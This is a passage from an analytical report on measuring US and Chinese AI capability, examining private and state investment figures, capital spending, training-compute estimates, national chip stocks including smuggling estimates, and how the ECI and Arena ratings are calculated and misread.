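Patent law has been another obstacle, because American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions*, a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the US patent office issued guidance in 2025 that in some respects broadened which AI inventions qualify. That September, a panel at the office overturned its own rejection of a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks without losing its earlier skills. If labs respond by filing more patents on training methods, the American count will rise even if their research stays the same.

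## Investment figures

A lab can build a strong model without publishing a paper or filing a patent, but it has to pay for chips, electricity, data and staff. Investment figures are meant to measure that spending. According to the AI Index, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to one. This is the most quoted comparison, but almost every other way of counting gives a much smaller ratio.

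### What the databases record

Stanford HAI takes its figures from Quid, a data company that records private funding rounds (mostly venture capital), acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. These totaled $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025, including $344.7 billion in private rounds and $214.4 billion in acquisitions. The comparison between countries includes only the private rounds.

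| Kind of money | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Private funding rounds | Quid's private total |
| Acquisitions, minority stakes, share offerings | Quid's wider corporate total |
| Capital spending on buildings and servers | Company accounts |
| Internal research budgets | Company accounts, usually without a separate figure for AI |
| State investment funds | Chinese business registers and specialist databases |

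Quid finds AI companies by searching business descriptions and websites for keywords, and Stanford HAI's private total covers those that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. All the money these companies raise counts as AI investment, however they spend it. In 2025 the category that includes model developers and AI infrastructure received $143.2 billion, or about 42% of private AI investment worldwide. Much of the rest went to companies that apply AI to medicine, finance or connected devices.

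Some deals that matter for capability fit none of Quid's categories. In July 2025, for example, Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a coding start-up, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license its technology. Quid does count acquisitions, but the price goes to the company's previous owners and adds nothing to its research budget.

A few large funding rounds strongly affect the national totals. OpenAI's $40 billion round made up 14% of the American total for 2025. Stanford HAI's growth rates imply that American investment was about 12 times China's in 2024, so the ratio nearly doubled in a year. Funding has since become more concentrated. Lee, in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, cites PitchBook data showing that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 67.3% of the world's AI venture funding.

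### Chinese state money

Quid's figures leave out most Chinese state investment. Much of it passes through guidance funds, which central and local governments set up to earn a return while supporting industries they favour. Lynch, summarising the AI Index, gives an estimate of $912 billion for these funds across many industries between 2000 and 2023. The AI portion, which she does not give, is $184 billion.

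Both numbers come from Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. They identified 1,863 government funds and traced the money through up to four layers of other funds to companies that make something. They classified companies as AI firms by searching their official registrations for 13 keywords, including "big data", "robotics" and "automation". By this test, China has about 1.4 million AI firms, of which 9,623 received government fund money. A factory-automation supplier could qualify, so the $184 billion probably overstates spending on AI in the usual sense.

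The $912 billion figure is also uncertain. Beraja and colleagues describe it in one place as the amount the funds invested and in another as the funds' total capital, which may include money not yet spent. State-owned companies and banks supplied part of it.

Spread over 9,623 firms, $184 billion comes to about $19 million each. That could support many start-ups but would not pay for a frontier lab. The government funds are also spread more evenly across China than private investors, and are relatively common in poorer provinces. At the time of investment, the firms they chose had produced about a third as much software as those private investors chose. The government-backed firms' output then grew faster in percentage terms, but it is unclear whether the returns justify the cost, according to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*.

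### How the ratio changes

The table adds state money and the capital spending of large technology firms. The state money is the $184 billion for China and Stanford HAI's total of $20.4 billion in public AI contracts and grants for the United States from 2013 to 2024. The 2025 rows assume that both governments kept spending at their average yearly rate. The capital spending figures are estimates by the investment firm Capital Group, as reported by Lee. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the rows that combine sources are calculated from the published figures.

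| Money included | Period | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 2025 | 286 | 12 | 23 |
| Private investment and state money | 2025 | 288 | 31 | 9 |
| Large firms' capital spending | 2025 | 425 | 57 | 7.5 |
| All three | 2025 | 713 | 88 | 8 |
| Private investment | 2013–2023 | 362 | 110 | 3.3 |
| Private investment and state money | 2013–2023 | 382 | 294 | 1.3 |

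The last row is the most surprising and the least certain. If only half of the $184 billion went to real AI companies, the ratio would be 1.9. Some money may also be counted twice, because 4,115 of the firms had private investors too and Quid may have recorded the government's share of joint rounds. Still, the two countries' recorded totals up to 2023 were much closer than in the 2025 headline figure. Since then, American private investment has grown enormously, while China's has fallen to a small fraction of it.

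Capital spending gives a steadier comparison because it includes companies that pay for AI out of their own profits. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion in 2026 and six American ones to spend more than $785 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. The gap is wider for data centres alone. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American firms spent five times as much on them as Chinese firms in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

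All these ratios are harder to interpret because a dollar buys different things in China and the United States. Moody's notes that buildings, cooling and land cost less in China and that regional governments offer subsidies and cheap energy. But equipment such as chips and servers makes up as much as three-quarters of the cost of American data-centre projects, according to an Oxford Economics estimate reported by Jiang (2026). Export controls keep Chinese firms from legally buying the best chips, so equal budgets would not buy equal computing power.

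Prices also change over time. China's chip imports rose 58% in value in the first seven months of 2026 but only about 8% in volume, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. The average price per chip therefore rose by about 46%. Part of the increase may reflect a shift to better chips, but memory prices also rose sharply, and an analyst who looked only at spending would mistake higher prices for extra capacity.

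### Announced, committed and spent

Headlines about AI investment often report planned spending. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate as a $500 billion data-centre project, although the plan was to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. That September OpenAI signed a $300 billion, five-year contract with Oracle that begins in 2027. The contract would cost OpenAI an average of $60 billion a year, compared with the $16.3 billion it spent on all compute in 2025.

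Announcements can also repeat earlier plans. Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported in June that China was drafting a five-year, 2 trillion yuan programme of data centres. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that in January 2025 officials had already projected the same sum over five years. Anyone adding up announcements could count it twice. The sum also averages only about $59 billion a year.

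Company accounts are better evidence, and the large cloud companies report every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion for the first nine months. Their combined full-year forecast rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. That is nearly three times the 2024 level, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so a fall in spending can reflect a supply shortage.

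Even reported spending depends on definitions. Some companies include finance leases, which work much like buying on credit, and others don't. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* recalculates the figures consistently from regulatory filings and puts 2025 spending at nearly $500 billion, including Oracle. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) gives about $420 billion for AI infrastructure at major American technology firms. Stanford HAI's claim that Google alone spent more than $150 billion in 2025 is almost certainly wrong. Fitzgerald's growth rate implies about $24 billion for the third quarter of that year, or $96 billion over four such quarters.

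Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. Capital spending also leaves out future commitments. Moody's Ratings (2026) counted $969 billion in lease commitments at five American companies, and Fortune (2026) puts the portion for data-centre leases that have not yet begun at $662 billion. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) predicts that companies will rely more on leases and guarantees, which would make capital spending a less complete measure of what they are building.

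### Suppliers that fund their customers

In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Microsoft buys many of its chips from Nvidia. Some of the same money can therefore appear as private investment in Anthropic, as revenue and capital spending at Microsoft, and as revenue at Nvidia. This overlap is the main reason the combined row in the table above is unreliable.

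Chip makers' investments in AI labs do lead to chips in data centres. But they are weaker evidence of a lab's quality than outside investments, because a chip maker expects part of the money back in sales. The amounts can also shrink. In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, but the investment the two companies announced the following February was $30 billion.

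Valuations can be mistaken for money raised. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion. The valuation is the price per new share multiplied by the total number of shares, and Anthropic could spend only the $13 billion. A rising valuation helps a lab raise more money later and pay staff in shares, but it is an estimate of future profits, which depend on customers and competitors as well as models.

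### From money to models

Renting existing servers is the fastest way to turn money into capability, since a lab can begin experiments as soon as it has access. Not all of the spending goes to research, though, and nearly half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 paid for running models for users. New data centres take much longer to add capability. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres that may last up to 40 years. Meta has signed leases that do not start until 2029. Goujon and colleagues identify power supply and transmission as the main limit on new data centres outside China, so a company that has the chips may still have to wait for a grid connection.

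Once the servers are running, a lab needs months of experiments, a full training run and a period of testing. Money spent on rented servers may therefore affect a model within a year, while money committed to a new site probably takes two years or more.

Spending on data and salaries takes effect sooner but is harder to track. Labs pay firms such as Mercor, which raised $350 million in October 2025, to find specialists who help train their models. Spending on salaries and spending on chips also reinforce each other, because researchers prefer labs where they can run more experiments, and they learn more there. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that a shortage of compute was behind China's gaps in talent, models and applications.

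These delays make recent history hard to interpret. Goujon and colleagues find that Chinese firms narrowed the gap in model capability even as the gap in data-centre spending widened. The American spending of 2025 may not yet have had its full effect, or Chinese labs may have learned to get more capability from less spending. Chinese labs also use resources that do not appear in Chinese budgets. Some rent servers abroad, so the capital spending appears in another company's accounts, and some train on the outputs of American models, whose developers paid for the original research.

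### Judging countries and labs by money

The Next Web presented the AI Index as showing that China had nearly closed the performance gap with the United States while spending 23 times less. The performance measure was Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, where a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, scored 2.7% below Anthropic's best in March 2026. But the spending figure counts private investment, which went mostly to other Chinese companies, while ByteDance pays for its AI largely from its own profits. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reports that the company was considering capital spending for 2026 of more than five times the $12.4 billion that private investors put into all Chinese AI companies in 2025.

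For countries, large firms' capital spending is the most useful of these figures. It includes parent companies, is published within weeks of each quarter's end, and puts the United States first and China second, the same order as in frontier models. But two countries are too few to establish a relationship, and the size of the spending gap indicates little about the size of the gap in models. US spending has been seven or ten times China's, while Chinese models have lagged by months. State programmes can also spend heavily for little return. DigiChina's *Forum* describes Chinese local governments racing to build data centres to meet targets, often without considering whether the local grid could supply them.

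Private funding data capture OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI but miss the labs at Google DeepMind, Meta, ByteDance and Alibaba, which their parent companies fund. Funding is also as much a result of capability as a cause of it, because investors put in the most money after a lab's models have succeeded.

Among the leading companies, spending is a poor guide to rank. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, but the Llama 4 models it released that April disappointed users, and it postponed the largest one. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute that year and topped the Arena leaderboard the following March. The two sums are not strictly comparable because Meta's servers also run its social networks and will last for years, but the gap is too large for these factors to explain fully.

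DeepSeek is the best-known example of a low-cost success. It estimated that V3's final training run cost $5.6 million at assumed rental prices, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Its real budget was certainly much larger. The hedge fund High-Flyer, run by the same founder, had paid for its chips and staff, so an analyst searching for venture rounds in 2024 would have found no sign of this funding.

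## Compute as a measure of capability

Labs spend much of their money on compute because it improves their models predictably. Developers train a language model by running text through it and adjusting its parameters to reduce errors, so extra compute lets them train a larger model or use more text. If a developer keeps its methods fixed and adds compute, scores rise along a smooth curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives an equation that relates the number of training operations directly to benchmark accuracy.

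Chips are also easier to count than ideas, because a handful of companies design nearly all of them and analysts can estimate their number and location from company accounts, customs records and satellite images of data centres.

The word "compute" can refer to one training run, one lab or a whole country:

| Quantity | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | All the operations used to train one model | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 |
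| A lab's total compute | All the chips a lab can use, for any purpose | About 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
| A country's chip stock | All the AI chips in a country, whoever uses them | About 1.9 million H100-equivalents for China at the end of 2025 |

FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) measure an amount of computation. H100-equivalents measure computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. A lab with a large capacity may use most of it to serve customers, and a country with many chips may have no lab that wants to train a frontier model.

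### Estimating training compute

When a developer doesn't report its training compute, outsiders can estimate it from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its model database, uses this formula:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, typically 30% to 50% in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, the equivalent of running its 200,000-chip cluster for 51 days. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives:

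246 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI's table lists 5.0 × 10²⁶, which would require 57% utilisation. The two figures probably rest on different assumptions, and the chip-hours are based on a guess at how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3.

If the developer reports the model's size and the amount of training text, analysts can count the operations instead:

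training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but activates 22 billion at a time. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists 36 trillion tokens for smaller Qwen3 models. With that token count, the formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure. Using all 235 billion parameters would overstate the total more than tenfold.

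DeepSeek disclosed enough about V3 to compare the two methods. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the operations formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reported 2.788 million chip-hours give the same total if utilisation was 33%, which is within the usual range. But DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which its chips process twice as fast, and utilisation measured against that speed was only 17%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware formula usually requires a guess about utilisation.

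When developers disclose almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI infers its compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a given score would normally require. This method overestimates compute for efficient labs because it counts the gains from their better techniques as extra compute. Analysts can't use these estimates to test whether compute predicts scores, because the estimates are derived from scores. Epoch AI warns against doing so and records the method behind each estimate so that analysts can exclude the ones inferred from benchmarks.

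Epoch AI also labels each estimate by its likely error. In 90% of cases, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. The best-documented models are mostly open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Of the eight models that score above 147 on the ECI in Epoch AI's December 2025 data, only GPT-5 and Grok 4 have compute estimates, and both are speculative.

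### How well compute predicts scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the link on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

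The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The period effect captures progress that the whole field shares, and the developer effect captures one company's lasting advantages.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and the developer explains about 14%. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. They base this on the gain in scores between the best models at the start and end of the period, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Scores rose by 2.5 log-odds between the two models, and the extra compute alone would have raised them by 2.9. GPT-4.5 fell short of that because it used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models.

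The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is a third-party estimate and is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Even if GPT-4.5 had used only as much compute as Grok 4, compute would still account for 2.2 of the 2.5. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute remained the main driver when they excluded all models with estimates from that source.

This is good evidence that compute has pushed the frontier forward, because the two models differ in compute by a factor of about 5,000. It is much weaker evidence about which lab has the best model in a given month, when labs' compute budgets are closer. By the same equation, some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within a single company, after adjusting for release date, the most efficient tenth of models use compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth.

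Compute may be a better guide to the best possible result than to the result of any one model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the highest accuracy developers reach after post-training (the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text) is easier to predict from compute than the accuracy of the untuned models. This upper limit was fairly stable over time on four of the six benchmarks.

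Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's table includes them, and the pattern there is much weaker:

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Confidence | ECI score (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 125.8 (118.6–130.4) |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 350 | Likely | 138.7 (135.4–140.1) |
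| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8 | Likely | 139.4 (134.2–141.3) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 (145.1–149.4) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 | Likely | 145.3 (141.9–148.4) |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | Confident | 139.6 (135.2–143.1) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 (fixed by definition) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 145.1 (142.8–147.0) |

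Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B Thinking came out in the same month. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute and scored 2.2 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though their error ranges overlap. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At those rates, the compute gap equals almost three years of growth and the score gap less than two months.

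Errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain this. The two models could have used equal compute only if Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 were at least ten times too high or its figure for Qwen3 several times too low, and probably both. Qwen3's score may overstate its capability if Alibaba tuned the model for benchmarks, but Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese lab, did about as well with slightly less compute. Each of these models still took more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over 100 times as much compute as the formula gives for a model with 3 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

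### Why similar scores can cost different amounts

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so researchers often multiply training compute by this gain in efficiency to get "effective compute". If methods become three times as efficient and a lab also uses five times as much training compute, its effective compute rises 15-fold.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a gain of two to six times a year. Epoch AI's informal essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with a plausible range of two to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability, so it measures how fast followers can reduce the compute needed to match an earlier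 model. The compute gap implied by China's average seven-month lag depends heavily on the rate. A follower seven months behind would need about a quarter of the leader's compute at tenfold a year, and about an eleventh at 60-fold.

Some algorithmic improvements help more at larger scale, so better algorithms do not make chips unnecessary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The experiments stop far below frontier scale, so the size of the advantage there is uncertain. Epoch AI's essay also attributes much of the measured progress to better training data.

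Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, can also make compute figures misleading, because the recorded figure leaves out the compute that trained the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed 3% of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an Epoch AI paper, therefore excludes distilled models when it estimates how capability depends on compute. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on synthetic text, may help explain why Mertens and colleagues rate Microsoft as one of the most efficient developers.

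Many compute estimates leave out reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good answers. The operations formula counts the text used in initial training, so Epoch AI lists the same 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the April and July versions of Qwen3-235B. The July version scored 5.9 points higher, and some of that gain probably came from training that the figure leaves out. The omitted compute can be large. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

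Final training runs also account for only part of research spending. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* concludes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for the whole project, because its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Judged by training compute alone, OpenAI would seem to have become less capable in the year it released a much stronger model.

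A model can also use more compute after training by reasoning for longer before it answers. Training compute doesn't include this, and neither does the ECI, which gives GPT-5.2 the same score at every setting from low effort to Pro. A lab with few chips might therefore match a rival on a benchmark but be unable to offer the same performance to millions of users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world could generate is growing three- to fourfold.

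### Compute at the leading labs

A lab's total compute includes the failed experiments, reinforcement learning and serving of customers that estimates of training compute leave out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates total compute for five American companies from financial filings, analysts' reports and the companies' disclosures about electrical power. The last column gives each company's best ECI score in the December 2025 data.

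| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Best ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 152.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 154.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 149.9 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Not listed |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 147.4 |

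Total compute ranks the four labs that have ECI scores in almost the same order as the ECI does. The only difference is at the top, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind have overlapping ranges on both measures. Four labs are too few to establish a rule, and Meta's 2025 models disappointed users even though it had more compute than SpaceXAI. Causation also runs both ways, because labs use much of their compute to serve customers, and a lab with better models attracts more customers.

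Ranking companies by the chips they own would give a very different order, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. On that basis Oracle, which has no leading model, ranks above Anthropic. Even SpaceX, which owns its data centres, now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### National chip stocks

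The latest national figures come from customs records and estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's own production is still small, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

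Data on individual clusters show a similar pattern but are less complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about 75% of recorded performance in the United States and 15% in China, from a dataset that covers an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's cluster data and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only systems that analysts could verify. It leaves China out of its chart of planned clusters.

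Satellite images fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them and a model of the site's cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million. That makes Horinger about 5% as large as Colossus 2, although Epoch AI's report on the site gives 7%. Estimates from the same organisation can differ this much, which is a reason not to read much into small changes in national shares.

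Smuggled chips are the largest source of uncertainty in China's total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each probably handles. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

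The documented smuggling cases equal about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself, which puts that legal stock at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling would raise China's total to about 1.5 million at the low end, 1.9 million at the median and 2.8 million at the high end. At the median, China's share of the world's stock rises from about 5% to between 8% and 9%. The result depends mainly on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. Trade statistics offer some independent support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

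Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American export controls generally allow. Those chips count towards the country where they are located, or towards the cloud company that owns them, even if a Chinese lab uses them to train a model. Epoch AI leaves this capacity out of its smuggling estimate because the chips never enter China. A count of chips in China therefore understates the computing power Chinese labs can use, and there is no reliable public figure for the difference.

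H100-equivalents are also not all equally useful. Analysts calculate them by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that this ratio leaves out much of what determines a chip's performance, such as its memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. The measure also misses improvements in other chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

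Most of a country's chips are used outside frontier labs. The five labs in the table above used about 6 million of the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs advertising, recommendations and other companies' products. An Epoch AI essay, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, makes the same point.

### Compute compared with papers and patents

Compute identifies the leading labs far better than papers or patents do. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in rankings of cited papers or patent holders, but they are first and third in total compute. Compute data are also more recent, because chip makers report sales every quarter and the chips start running weeks or months later, whereas a patent may not be cited for years. Compute is hard to fake, but the smuggling estimates show that it is easier to hide.

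Compute ranks countries correctly by AI capability but is a poor guide to the size of the gap between them. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but its best models have been about seven months ahead. Compute is probably a better measure of how many frontier models a country could train at once, and how many people could use them, than of how good its best model is. Chip counts also leave out the skill of a lab's researchers, the quality of its data and how it divides its chips between training new models, serving customers and safety work.

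## Model counts and benchmark scores

A lab's models indicate its capability more directly than its chips do. Analysts compare models by counting the important ones or by testing them.

### Counting notable models

In 2025 the United States produced 50 notable models and China 30, according to Stanford HAI. South Korea produced five, and Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong one each. The count uses Epoch AI's selection criteria, which include high citation rates as well as state-of-the-art results and historical significance, so it depends partly on citations. Like citation counts, it is least complete for the latest year and probably favours developers of open-weight models.

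The count weights every notable model equally. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had seven, but Anthropic's best model scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that December, at 149.9 to Alibaba's 145.3. LG AI Research, a South Korean lab, had four notable models, the same number as DeepSeek. The worldwide total fell from 119 in 2023 to 95 in 2025, while the top ECI score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro.

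National totals also depend on how analysts assign models to countries. Stanford HAI uses full counting for models too, so a single co-author abroad can add a model to a second country's total. Epoch AI listed Gemini 3 Pro as both American and British in its December 2025 data but only as American in its 2026 data, and this change in labeling removed a frontier model from Britain's total.

### How the ECI combines different tests

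No benchmark covers every model. Developers stop running old tests once their models pass them easily, and new tests come too late for old models. The ECI gets around this with item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates three things at once: each model's capability, each benchmark's difficulty, and each benchmark's slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI uses this formula:

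expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty (145.4), but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

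Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that were tested on different ones. Suppose model A has only a physics score and model B only a coding score. If other models tested on both usually score lower on coding, the method treats the coding test as harder and gives B more credit for the same score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index links 41 benchmarks this way. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about a model's ability.

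Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so it is meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results and refits its statistical model. In the December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the 2026 data, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.7 to 153.5, although neither AI model has changed.

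The index also assumes that one number can describe a model, though two models with equal ECI scores can be good at different things. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four separate skills instead of a single score, on the grounds that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena's website enters a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena then finds the ratings that best predict all the votes, with a formula familiar from chess:

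chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal Arena ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead makes a win ten times as likely as a loss. Stanford HAI uses Arena's "style control" ratings, which adjust for the length and formatting of answers because voters tend to like long, neatly formatted ones.

### The 2.7% gap and the seven-month gap

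In April 2026 the AI Index announced that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Stanford HAI based this on Arena ratings from March, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. Putting the 39-point difference into the formula gives:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) = 0.556

Users would therefore choose Claude's answer in about 56 of every 100 comparisons, leaving ties aside. Stanford HAI instead divided 39 by 1,464 and reported a lead of 2.7%. That percentage has no meaning, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%, but Claude would still win about 56% of the time. The AI Index also gives the 49-point gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4%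 in another, apparently because it divided by different ratings.

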